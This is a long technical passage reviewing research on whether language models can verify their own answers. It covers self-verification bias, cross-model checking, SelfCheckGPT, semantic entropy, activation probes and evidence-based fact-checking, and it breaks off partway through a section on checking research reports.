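The easiest way to check a model's answer is to ask the same model whether it is right, which researchers call self-verification. The risk is that whatever led the model to a wrong answer will also lead it to approve that answer. In the experiments so far, models accept more of their own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers. But only one of these experiments does much to rule out simpler explanations, and its questions were about medical images.

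Suppose model A writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 and then, when asked to check this, accepts it. There are three possible explanations:

- **A accepts most answers.** It would have accepted 1925 as well.
- **The error is hard for everyone.** Another model, B, would also have accepted 1887.
- **The error is A's own.** A accepts 1887 but rejects B's equally plausible answer, 1900, while B does the reverse.

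Two models must each judge both sets of errors to show whether a model is worse at catching its own errors or its errors are just more convincing. Suppose model A accepts 60% of its own errors and 40% of model B's. If B also accepts 60% of A's errors and 40% of its own, then A's errors are more convincing to both models.

The explanations also have different remedies. A stricter threshold helps if A accepts too many claims, and a reference or a more knowledgeable verifier helps if the error is hard to detect. Replacing A with a different verifier that is no better overall helps only if A is lenient towards its own errors.

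### One model's errors and three kinds of foil

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on TriviaQA, a collection of factual questions with short answers. Gemma first answered each question from memory. In a separate prompt, the researchers showed it the question and the answer it had given, and asked whether that answer was correct, "Y" or "N". Finally, they asked it for the correct answer.

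Gemma answered 75.5% of 7,227 questions correctly, always choosing the most probable next word. A check that merely repeated these choices would have accepted every answer. When Gemma checked its own answers, it did better than that, accepting 98% of the right ones but still 68% of the wrong ones.

For 1,929 of the questions, GPT-4o also wrote three wrong answers, called foils. The plausible foil was close in meaning to the right answer, the easy foil was on topic but clearly wrong, and the unrelated foil came from a different subject. If the question asked when the Eiffel Tower opened, the foils might be 1887, 1650 and "a blue whale". The prompt attributed the answer to a "candidate", without revealing who had written it.

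Kumaran and colleagues summarised the results with two measures from signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of true answers that the verifier accepts and $F$ is its false acceptance rate, sensitivity and response bias are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2.05. A $d'$ of 0 means that the verifier accepts true and false answers equally often. A negative $c$ means that it leans towards "yes". For example, a verifier that accepts 84% of all answers, true or false, has a $d'$ of 0 and a $c$ of about −1.

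| Answer shown to Gemma | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Response bias ($c$) | Answer changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 | 49% of wrong answers (main experiment) |
| Plausible foil | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 | 75% |
| Easy foil | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 | 93% |
| Unrelated foil | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 | 99% |

Gemma accepted its own wrong answers almost twice as often as plausible foils. If the underlying scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.90 for Gemma's own errors and 0.97 for plausible foils.

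The change in response bias adds little to this. Gemma accepted at least 97% of true answers in every condition, and when that share hardly changes, $c$ rises almost automatically as the model accepts fewer wrong answers. One caption in the paper describes the bias towards "yes" as specific to the model's own answers, while the text attributes it to how difficult an answer is to judge. The text's explanation fits better, because the bias is also smaller for unrelated foils than for plausible ones, and Gemma wrote neither kind.

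It is also unclear where the true answers in the foil conditions came from. The paper counts between 0% and 8% of the foils as correct, depending on the kind of foil. If 8% of the plausible foils were correct and accepting them counted as an error, Gemma's actual false acceptance rate for these foils would be about 25% instead of 31%.

A bigger problem is that the foils covered all 1,929 questions, including those Gemma could answer, while its own errors came only from questions it had got wrong. A model that knows the tower opened in 1889 can easily reject 1887. When Gemma replaced a foil, its new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time, so it knew the answers to most of these questions. Its replacements for its own errors were right only about a third of the time.

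This difference could explain the whole gap. Suppose Gemma got a quarter of the questions wrong and accepted 59% of the plausible foils on those questions, the same rate as for its own errors. It would then need to accept only 22% of the foils on the other questions to reach the overall figure of 31%. A fairer test would compare how often it accepts its own errors with how often it accepts plausible foils for the same questions.

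Whatever the cause, testing with foils makes self-verification look better than it is. If a filter deleted every answer that Gemma rejected in the main experiment, the share of wrong answers would fall from 24.5% to about 18%. If Gemma had accepted only 31% of its own errors, the rate at which it accepted plausible foils, the share would have fallen to 9%.

Self-verification still helped somewhat. Gemma's second answers were right 79.2% of the time, up 3.7 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, improved from 58.5% to 63.2%, although it accepted half of its wrong answers. The bias towards accepting answers depends on the task. In the "neutral" cases of an entailment test, where one text neither supports nor contradicts another, Gemma accepted only 55% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones.

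### Six models judge one another's errors

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models judge their own errors and one another's. The models, all small, open and able to read images, first answered questions from five medical collections, such as which organ a scan shows or where an abnormality lies. Each model then judged all 20,394 wrong answers, for a total of 122,364 judgements. The models saw the image, the question and the answer, but not who had written it.

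To separate the possible causes, the researchers fitted a statistical model to these judgements. If $p$ is the probability that verifier $v$ accepts a wrong answer written by model $g$ to a question from collection $d$, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_v + \beta_g + \gamma_d + \delta_v[v=g] + u$$

Here $\alpha_v$ measures how readily the verifier accepts wrong answers in general, $\beta_g$ how convincing the author's errors are to verifiers in general, and $\gamma_d$ differences between collections. The term $u$ accounts for differences between individual questions and answers, including questions on which a particular verifier is unusually lenient. The bracket is 1 if the verifier wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so $\delta_v$ measures how much more readily the verifier accepts its own errors than the other terms predict.

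The result is an odds ratio, $e^{\delta_v}$. A 30% chance of acceptance means odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises these odds to about 1, a 50% chance, and a ratio of 8.53 raises them to 3.66, a 79% chance. The third column below shows this conversion for each verifier. The last two columns come from a smaller experiment with 1,200 answers, half of them right.

| Verifier | Odds ratio for own errors | Own errors accepted, if 30% of others' are | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers (points) | Extra acceptance of own right answers (points) |
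|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 50% | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 50% | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 58% | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 65% | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 70% | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 79% | 13.0 | 14.0 |

All six verifiers were significantly more likely to accept their own errors than other models'. But the converted percentages apply to a single borderline answer. The average difference across many answers is smaller, because a verifier would accept or reject many of them regardless of which model wrote them. In the smaller experiment, the verifiers accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models'. For MedGemma, which had the largest odds ratio, the difference was only 13 points.

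The models were also too permissive in general, accepting 71% of their own wrong answers on average. On PathVQA, the pathology collection, the reported averages imply that they accepted about 81% of their own right answers and 74% of their wrong ones, so their acceptance was very weak evidence that an answer was right.

### Favouring its own answer, or making the same mistake twice?

The verifiers were also more lenient towards their own right answers, by about 10 points on average. Jin and colleagues conclude that the models favour their own output in general, but more strongly when it is wrong. This leniency was on average 7.1 points greater for wrong answers than for right ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 12.0. Much of that difference came from Gemma-4, without which the average would be 3.3 points. In terms of odds, no single verifier showed a significant difference after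 correction for multiple tests.

A verifier that works out its own answer and compares it with the one it was given would show the same pattern, even with no preference for its own output. It would approve its own error when it repeated the mistake, as these models did in 79% of cases when they answered again without seeing their first answer. It would reject another model's error if that error differed from its own answer. It would also accept more of its own right answers than of other models', because it can answer all of those questions at least sometimes, while other models' right answers include some it can't work out.

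This explanation doesn't require the model to recognise its own writing, which models are mostly bad at. If it is right, a verifier should be just as likely to miss the same error in another model's answer. Jin and colleagues leave the cause open, but mention shared blind spots and answer style as possibilities.

Their proposed remedy, MirageCheck, tries to make the model do something other than answer the question again. It rechecks each accepted answer as follows:

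1. The model answers the question without seeing the original answer, which gives a rival answer.
2. It compares the two answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question about what in the image would distinguish them.
3. It answers this question from the image, without seeing either answer.
4. It reads its observation and chooses which of the two answers the observation supports, without knowing which was the original. The original stays accepted only if the model chooses it.

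If the rival answers for the Eiffel Tower's opening year are 1887 and 1889, they might lead to the question "What happened at the site in 1887?" A model that answers correctly that construction began could then reject 1887 as the opening year. Jin and colleagues tested the method only on images.

Averaged over the five collections, MirageCheck lowered the false acceptance rate from 73% to 40%, but the share of right answers accepted also fell, from about 84% to 62%. Balanced accuracy rose only from 55.5% to 61.2%. Much of the drop in false acceptances therefore came from rejecting more answers overall, both right and wrong.

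The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to factual claims in text, because the models were small and many of their errors must have come from misreading an image. In a separate comparison, models accepted their own wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 percentage points more often than those about ordinary images. The mechanism could still carry over, since a model that produces a wrong date from memory, such as 1887, may well produce the same date when asked to check it.

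### Checking within and across model families

If a verifier misses errors because it would make the same ones itself, it should do better on answers from models unlike itself. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* on nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles and questions that depend on general or scientific knowledge. Their main comparison used 21 models from four families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek), with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. The prompt told the verifier to act as a teacher marking a student's answer, so it didn't reveal which model had written the answer.

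The more accurate a model was at solving problems, the more of its own and its family's wrong answers it accepted. For answers from other families, the false acceptance rate fell slightly as accuracy rose. The researchers also measured "verifier gain", the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{right})$$

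The gain from verification is the estimated increase in accuracy if the answering model kept producing new answers until the verifier accepted one. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek verifiers, the gain was largest when they checked models from other families, smaller when they checked others in their own family, and minimal when they checked themselves.

These averages don't adjust for which model wrote each answer, so the apparent leniency towards familiar answers may have another explanation. A strong model's remaining errors are mostly on the hardest problems, while errors from other families include many blunders by small models. A verifier with no such leniency could therefore still accept more of its own errors. Jin and colleagues' statistical model does allow for these differences.

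Verifier gain also depends on how accurate the answers were before checking. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. The gain is 6.6 points if the author is right 90% of the time and 27.9 points if the author is right 40% of the time. A strong model checking itself would therefore have a small gain even if it judged every author's answers equally well.

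The strongest models may also find few errors in their own answers because they have already checked them. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Any errors that remain after this checking are ones the model has already missed once, so the checking acts like adversarial filtering by the model itself.

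After being trained to reason, both Qwen families solved more problems but accepted more of their own wrong answers. They did, however, become more useful for verifying other families' answers.

The researchers then measured how similar models' answers were by comparing embeddings of 12 models' solutions to the same problems, for 24 pairs within families and 108 pairs across families. A verifier accepted more of another model's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. Across families, the gain fell as similarity rose. The researchers found similar trends when they instead measured the probability the verifier assigned to the other model's text, adjusting for texts that were predictable to every model.

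Similarity was therefore a better guide than the family name, which can mislead. The DeepSeek models in this study, for example, are Qwen models trained further on output from DeepSeek's larger R1 model. But embeddings of whole solutions mix wording, format and reasoning, so the correlation doesn't show whether verifiers miss errors because the style is familiar or because they would make the same errors. The distinction matters for single claims. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887" has almost no style, but two models can still get the date wrong in the same way.

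The most relevant result for factual claims is that gains were consistently larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than in questions about general or specialist knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku for repeated digits is far easier than solving the puzzle. But checking from memory when the Eiffel Tower opened requires the same knowledge as answering the question, so a verifier from another family helps only if it knows the date.

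### When does a second model help?

A second model could still help if the two models miss different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 Korean texts, a mix of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the texts and then planted five errors in each. Claude itself and three models from other developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash) each looked for the errors, and an automatic procedure compared their findings with the planted errors.

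The experiment shows whether a different reviewer finds different errors. It doesn't measure how often a model overlooks its own unintended mistakes, because Claude planted these errors on instruction.

Replacing Claude with another model brought no clear benefit. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.3%, not significantly higher than the 28.6% for Claude reviewing the text in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower than Claude, at 24.0%, so using a different model didn't make up for using a weaker one. On code, Claude scored highest, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On the tutorials, all six set-ups with another model scored higher than all four with Claude, but Song didn't test these differences between kinds of text for significance.

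One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), significantly more than the 64 (42.7%) found by two Claude reviews. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two GPT-5.4 reviews, finding 82 errors to their 76 on the 29 texts where the comparison was possible. The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

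Reviews by different models overlapped less than repeated reviews by one model. Two reviews by Claude shared 52% of the errors that either found, compared with an average of 41% for a review by Claude and one by another model. But reviewers that find different numbers of errors also overlap less, even without distinctive blind spots.

The data on Claude have some problems. Song excluded one set of Claude's reviews after finding that 92% of its descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and couldn't check the remaining Claude records against raw output. In one of the three runs, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, but the automatic procedure relied partly on keywords to compare them with Korean descriptions, which may have made Claude look worse than it was.

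Only one of the five errors in each text was factual. GPT-5.4 found 58% of these factual errors, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found 48%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 35%. In a separate test on 12 news articles from one source, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the errors and Claude found 55.8%, with three reviews each. Together they found 86.0%, but this combines six reviews, so some of the improvement would be expected from the extra attempts alone.

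A second model can also reject true statements because it lacks information that the first model has. Song estimates from an unvalidated keyword search that gaps or biases in training caused 9.4% of the other models' 1,995 false alarms. Most of these reviews flagged a feature or tool as non-existent when the model that wrote the text had information about it. For factual claims, a verifier with older training data could make the same mistake about recent events.

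## Do repeated samples or internal signals expose a confident falsehood?

Asking a model whether its own answer is right often fails, because it labels many of its wrong answers correct. Two other methods also need no reference text. Researchers can ask the question repeatedly and check whether the answers agree, or they can look for signs of error in the model's activations. Repeated sampling works fairly well when a model is guessing, because guesses vary, but fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Activations reveal some of these repeated errors, although a detector trained on one dataset can do no better than chance on another.

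### Asking twenty more times

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, assume that a model repeats facts it knows and varies details it makes up. After the words "Lionel Messi is a", a model will probably give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so whichever one it picks will probably be wrong. Their method has four steps:

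1. The model writes an answer with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at 0.
2. It answers the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1, so that the answers can differ.
3. A scorer compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the 20 samples.
4. The sentence's score is its average disagreement with the samples. A score near 1 suggests that it is false.

The researchers tried five ways of doing the comparison. One uses an entailment model. If $z_e$ and $z_c$ are its raw outputs for "entailment" and "contradiction" when it compares a sentence with sample $n$, the sentence's score over $N$ samples is

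$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{e^{z_c^{(n)}}}{e^{z_e^{(n)}}+e^{z_c^{(n)}}}$$

This version leaves out the "neutral" verdict, so a sample that never mentions the Eiffel Tower's opening date still counts as evidence for or against 1887. Another version asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, and scores "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, so a true detail that few samples mention may look false. The version that needs the least compute finds the word in the sentence that is rarest across the samples.

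GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured how well each method found the false sentences using the area under the precision-recall curve, where random scoring gets 73.0, the percentage of sentences that are false. The version that asks a language model scored 93.4, while the best method based on GPT-3's own word probabilities scored 87.5.

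But many of these errors were major, and some passages were entirely invented. When the researchers excluded those passages and looked only for wholly invented sentences, the score was 53.2, compared with 29.7 for random scoring. Neither test isolates sentences with one wrong detail, which most resemble plausible falsehoods.

### Measuring disagreement with semantic entropy

Differently worded answers can mean the same thing. The method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* therefore groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. The model answers a question ten times, and two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

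$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

This is the discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version uses the probabilities the model assigns to them, and the two perform similarly.

Suppose a model says when the Eiffel Tower opened ten times, with four answers of 1889, three of 1887 and three of 1900. The entropy is

$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 1.09$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If nine answers agree and one differs, it is 0.33. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give 2.30.

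The formula does not depend on which answer is right. If nine answers are 1887 and one is 1889, the entropy is 0.33, the same as when nine are 1889 and one is 1887. Any threshold that accepts the true answer, 1889, in the second case also accepts the false answer, 1887, in the first.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.79. This compared with 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true and 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. But the grouping can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

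Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed. They say it does not help with systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data. Because the method still beat detectors that can find both kinds, they conclude that many of the models' errors were arbitrary. The comparison used Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, which are now several generations old.

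### The same wrong answer every time

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the errors that repeated sampling should miss. It defines an error as self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. Under this strict definition, nine answers of 1887 and one of 1889 would count as an inconsistent error.

The study counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. For example, if a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 10 of each, the self-consistent share doubles from 25% to 50%. The study doesn't show whether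 this trend continues in the much stronger models of 2026.

The researchers then tested four types of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
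|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model if the answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy's result follows almost entirely from how the researchers defined the errors. They selected errors on which all the samples agreed, so the entropy of these errors is close to zero. True answers have equal or higher entropy, which keeps the AUROC at or below about 0.5. Building a test from the cases that one detector gets wrong has the same effect.

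The drop for probes is more informative, because the selection of errors didn't use activations. Self-consistent errors apparently also have activations more like those of true answers. But the probes still ranked most of these errors correctly, so the activations contain information that repeated sampling misses.

### Reading a second model's activations

Self-consistent errors often differ between models. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On the rest, Llama may have answered correctly, given a different wrong answer, or varied between several answers.

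Tan and colleagues used this difference by showing the question and answer to a second model and training another probe on its activations. The combined score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

where $s_M$ comes from the model that wrote the answer and $s_V$ from the second model. They chose the weight $\lambda$ on validation data. Unlike judging by a second model's verdict, this method never asks the second model for an opinion.

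Part of the gain probably comes from using a more knowledgeable model. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a probe on its own activations scored 0.825. A probe on Llama3.1-70B scored 0.874 alone, and combining the two raised this only to 0.879. A probe on the much smaller Llama3.2-3B scored 0.813 alone, but combining it with the Qwen probe raised the score to 0.845. The Llama3.2-3B result is better evidence that different models reveal different errors, because its probe was slightly worse than Qwen's and still improved the combination.

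Training a classifier seems to matter too. Manakul and colleagues instead scored GPT-3's sentences with other models' raw word probabilities, and some of those models did little better than random scoring.

### Wrong and certain, despite knowing the answer

A model may repeat an error because it never learned the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked instead for errors that a model makes with high certainty on questions it can answer. They did this in three steps:

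1. **Check knowledge.** The model sees three solved examples and answers a question six times, once with its most probable words and five times with some randomness. All six answers must match the correct one exactly.
2. **Change the setting.** The researchers put a short text before the question. In one version, a student asks for help with a big school project. In the other, students called Alice and Bob take a hard test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. They keep the cases in which the model now answers wrongly.
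3. **Measure certainty.** They use the probability of the answer's first word or word fragment, the gap between the two most probable choices, or semantic entropy.

They set the threshold between certain and uncertain answers to minimise the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which gave a stricter threshold than the natural mix would have.

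Between 10% and 40% of the errors still exceeded the threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Chat training made the problem worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the chat version's had a probability of 0.9 or more. Gemma-2-27B's errors had at least as much certainty as those of the 9-billion-parameter version.

These figures are shares of errors that the prompts helped to provoke on questions the model could otherwise answer, so they don't show how often a model makes a confident error in ordinary use. But the errors weren't purely random. With the chat version of Mistral on TriviaQA, 36% of the high-probability errors found in at least one of the two settings appeared in both, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors.

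The semantic entropy values from this study may not be comparable with the ones above, because the paper's formula averages the logarithms of the groups' probabilities without weighting them by size. Applied to the shares in the Eiffel example, it gives 1.20 for the nine-to-one split and 1.11 for the split of four, three and three, which reverses their order.

### What rephrasing can reveal

In Simhi and colleagues' experiment, removing the school project or the test from the prompt would restore the right answer. Changing a prompt can expose an error that repeating it would miss. Kim, Gal and colleagues used this idea to sort errors in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B up to 30 paraphrases of each factual question, varied the instructions and randomness settings, and added no hints.

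They called the original error a "semantic illusion" if any version produced the right answer, and a "confabulation" if every version produced a confident wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for arbitrary errors, which is nearly the opposite, so "recoverable" and "persistent" are clearer names for the two kinds of error.

With ten paraphrases, 62% of the questions the models first got wrong were recoverable and 36% were persistent. On the remaining 2%, the models never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once.

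An error can count as recoverable because of one lucky guess among many attempts, so recovery doesn't prove that the model has learned the answer. For the typical recoverable question, only 17% of the rephrasings produced the right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama, so a majority vote would usually keep the false answer. If each rephrasing had an independent 17% chance of being right, ten rephrasings would produce at least one right answer about 84% of the time. A verifier could detect the disagreement but not identify the true answer. It would also reject some true claims whose answers change with the wording.

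A model that repeatedly gets a question wrong does not always give the same wrong answer. It can give a different wrong year each time, or give 1887 every time for one wording of the question and 1889 every time for another. The table shows which method would detect a disagreement in each case.

| Answers to the original question | Answers to rephrased questions | Repeated sampling | Rephrasing |
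|---|---|---|---|
| 1887, 1900, 1925 | Various wrong years | Notices | Notices |
| Always 1887 | Sometimes 1889 | Misses | Notices |
| Always 1887 | Always 1887 | Misses | Misses |

Across all the methods Kim and colleagues tested, detection was 6% lower for persistent errors than for recoverable ones. The seven methods based on uncertainty didn't show this gap, missing an average of 34% of persistent errors and 36% of recoverable ones, though results varied widely between methods. Methods that read internal states did better on persistent errors than on recoverable ones, while those that relied on stated uncertainty did worst on persistent errors. However, miss rates alone can make a detector that flags almost everything look better than it is.

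Kim and colleagues also added an instruction that let the models say "I don't know" when uncertain. The share of persistent errors fell from 36% to 4%, because the models now expressed uncertainty at least once on most of those questions. Inviting models to admit uncertainty can therefore reveal many errors, but the seven methods missed half of the few persistent errors that remained. Since an error no longer counted as persistent if the model expressed uncertainty even once, the result doesn't show that the models would hesitate whenever they were wrong.

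### What does a probe learn?

While a model reads a question and answer, each of its layers produces a list of activations for every word or word fragment. A probe usually takes the list $h$ from one layer at the end of the answer. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability:

$$P(\text{false}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

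Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to answers labelled true or false. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model, while the sampling methods need ten or twenty extra answers. But the probe can use anything that separates true from false answers in its training data, including differences unrelated to truth.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found such a shortcut in RAGTruth. This dataset contains labelled outputs from answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text outputs, but in only 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

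A detector can seem to recognise hallucinations when it mostly recognises the task. ReDeEP, a leading detector based on internal states, had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.75, but a rule that flagged every data-to-text output and nothing else had 0.71. When each task was scored separately, one version of ReDeEP had only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data, and a simple probe could identify them perfectly from the activations.

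The researchers also trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. A simple probe's score fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and four other detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Detectors trained on one RAGTruth task also did poorly when tested on another.

Tan and colleagues' probes transferred much better between SciQ and TriviaQA, averaging 0.89 on inconsistent errors. Both datasets ask for short facts from memory, so moving between them was a smaller change. A probe that works on both may still fail on long answers written from a source.

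Results from 2026 are also mixed. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers built on individual neurons whose activity had predicted hallucinations. The study used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, training a classifier on each of six fields of knowledge and testing it on all six. In every model, the classifiers performed worse outside the field they were trained on, and the paper concludes that different fields involve different neurons.

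*Grounding Probes* (October 2026) reports better transfer. Its probes read the activations of a separate "observer" model, so they can check text from models whose internals are inaccessible. On HaluEval's question-answering items, they scored between 0.837 and 0.943. On RAGTruth, they scored 0.894 over all outputs together and 0.859 when averaged over the separate tasks, so the mix of tasks explained some of their success, but not most of it.

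This is the strongest evidence for transfer among these results, but HaluEval's false answers are manufactured. The probes' default threshold also became less accurate on the new data, so users would need labelled examples to reset it.

### Inserted falsehoods can be the easy ones

A falsehood inserted by a researcher may contradict the answer the model would give. The simplest test in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) is an extreme case. Probes separated true statements from false ones, such as Paris and Berlin as the capital of France, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. The model would almost certainly answer "Paris", so "Berlin" contradicts its own answer, whereas an error it makes repeatedly would not. The 400 test items also came from only 78 facts, so some of the same facts may have appeared in the probes' training data.

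The effect on a sampling method depends on what the method measures. SelfCheckGPT compares a claim with the samples, while semantic entropy in its basic form measures only how much the samples differ from one another. The table illustrates both with the claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887.

| Where the claim came from | Ten new answers | Answers that support 1887 | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
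| A researcher inserted it | 1889 ten times | 0% | 0 |
| The model guessed | 1887 four times, 1889 and 1900 three times each | 40% | 1.09 |
| The model usually makes this error | 1887 nine times, 1889 once | 90% | 0.33 |
| The model always makes this error | 1887 ten times | 100% | 0 |

A method that counts the answers that support a claim easily catches the inserted claim but accepts the model's repeated error, so it would look excellent on a test made only of insertions like this one. Semantic entropy accepts both claims because the ten new answers agree with one another in each case, so it would look useless on that test.

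The version of semantic entropy used for biographies partly avoids this. It turns each claim into several questions, collects three new answers to each, and adds the original claim to those answers before calculating the entropy. If the original claim is 1887, the entropy is 0.56 when all three new answers are 1889 and 0 when all three are 1887.

Manakul and colleagues were also wary of inserted errors. They noted that an earlier dataset, made by altering factual texts, might not reflect real hallucinations, so they had people label sentences that GPT-3 had generated.

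Researchers who insert falsehoods could have the model answer each question repeatedly and group the falsehoods by whether it produces them never, sometimes or nearly always. Reporting a false acceptance rate for each group would show whether a method catches falsehoods the model repeats or only those it would have contradicted anyway.

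## Does evidence let a verifier reject plausible falsehoods?

A verifier with a reference can check a claim without relying on what a model remembers or how consistently it answers. If a model always says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887, a page that gives 1889 still contradicts it. On MedHallu, GPT-4o mini accepted far fewer false answers when it had the relevant passage.

In that test, the researchers supplied the right passage. Normally, a verifier has to find the passage, judge whether it supports the claim, and combine the verdicts if it has split the text into parts. A verifier can miss a plausible falsehood at any of these steps, as three invented examples illustrate.

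| Step | False claim | Available evidence | How the claim survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the passage | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 | One page says that construction began in 1887, another that the tower opened in 1889 | The search finds only the first page, and the verifier takes the matching year as support |
| Relating it to the claim | The tower was the world's tallest structure in 1935 | The tower held the record from 1889 to 1930 | The verifier matches the topic but doesn't compare the years |
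| Combining the verdicts | After the tower opened, Eiffel designed the frame of the Statue of Liberty | The tower opened in 1889, Eiffel designed the frame, and the statue's dedication was in 1886 | Both parts are true on their own |

### Finding the passage

Claims in research reports are especially hard to look up because the evidence may be spread over several papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied long reports that language models with search tools wrote about research questions.

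They first tested how well people could check such reports. Specialists with PhD-level expertise in fields such as public health and control theory checked claims in reports on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were falsehoods the researchers made by altering real sentences, for example by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualifier or citing the wrong source.

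The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Since 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false, answering "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%. The specialists must have accepted between 28% and 47% of the manufactured falsehoods, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they judged correctly.

Labels this unreliable can't show whether a verifier is right. Huang and colleagues therefore let verifiers challenge the labels, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

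1. A verifier judges every claim in the test.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor compares this argument with the one behind the current label and keeps the stronger.
4. The researchers update the labels and only then score the verifier.

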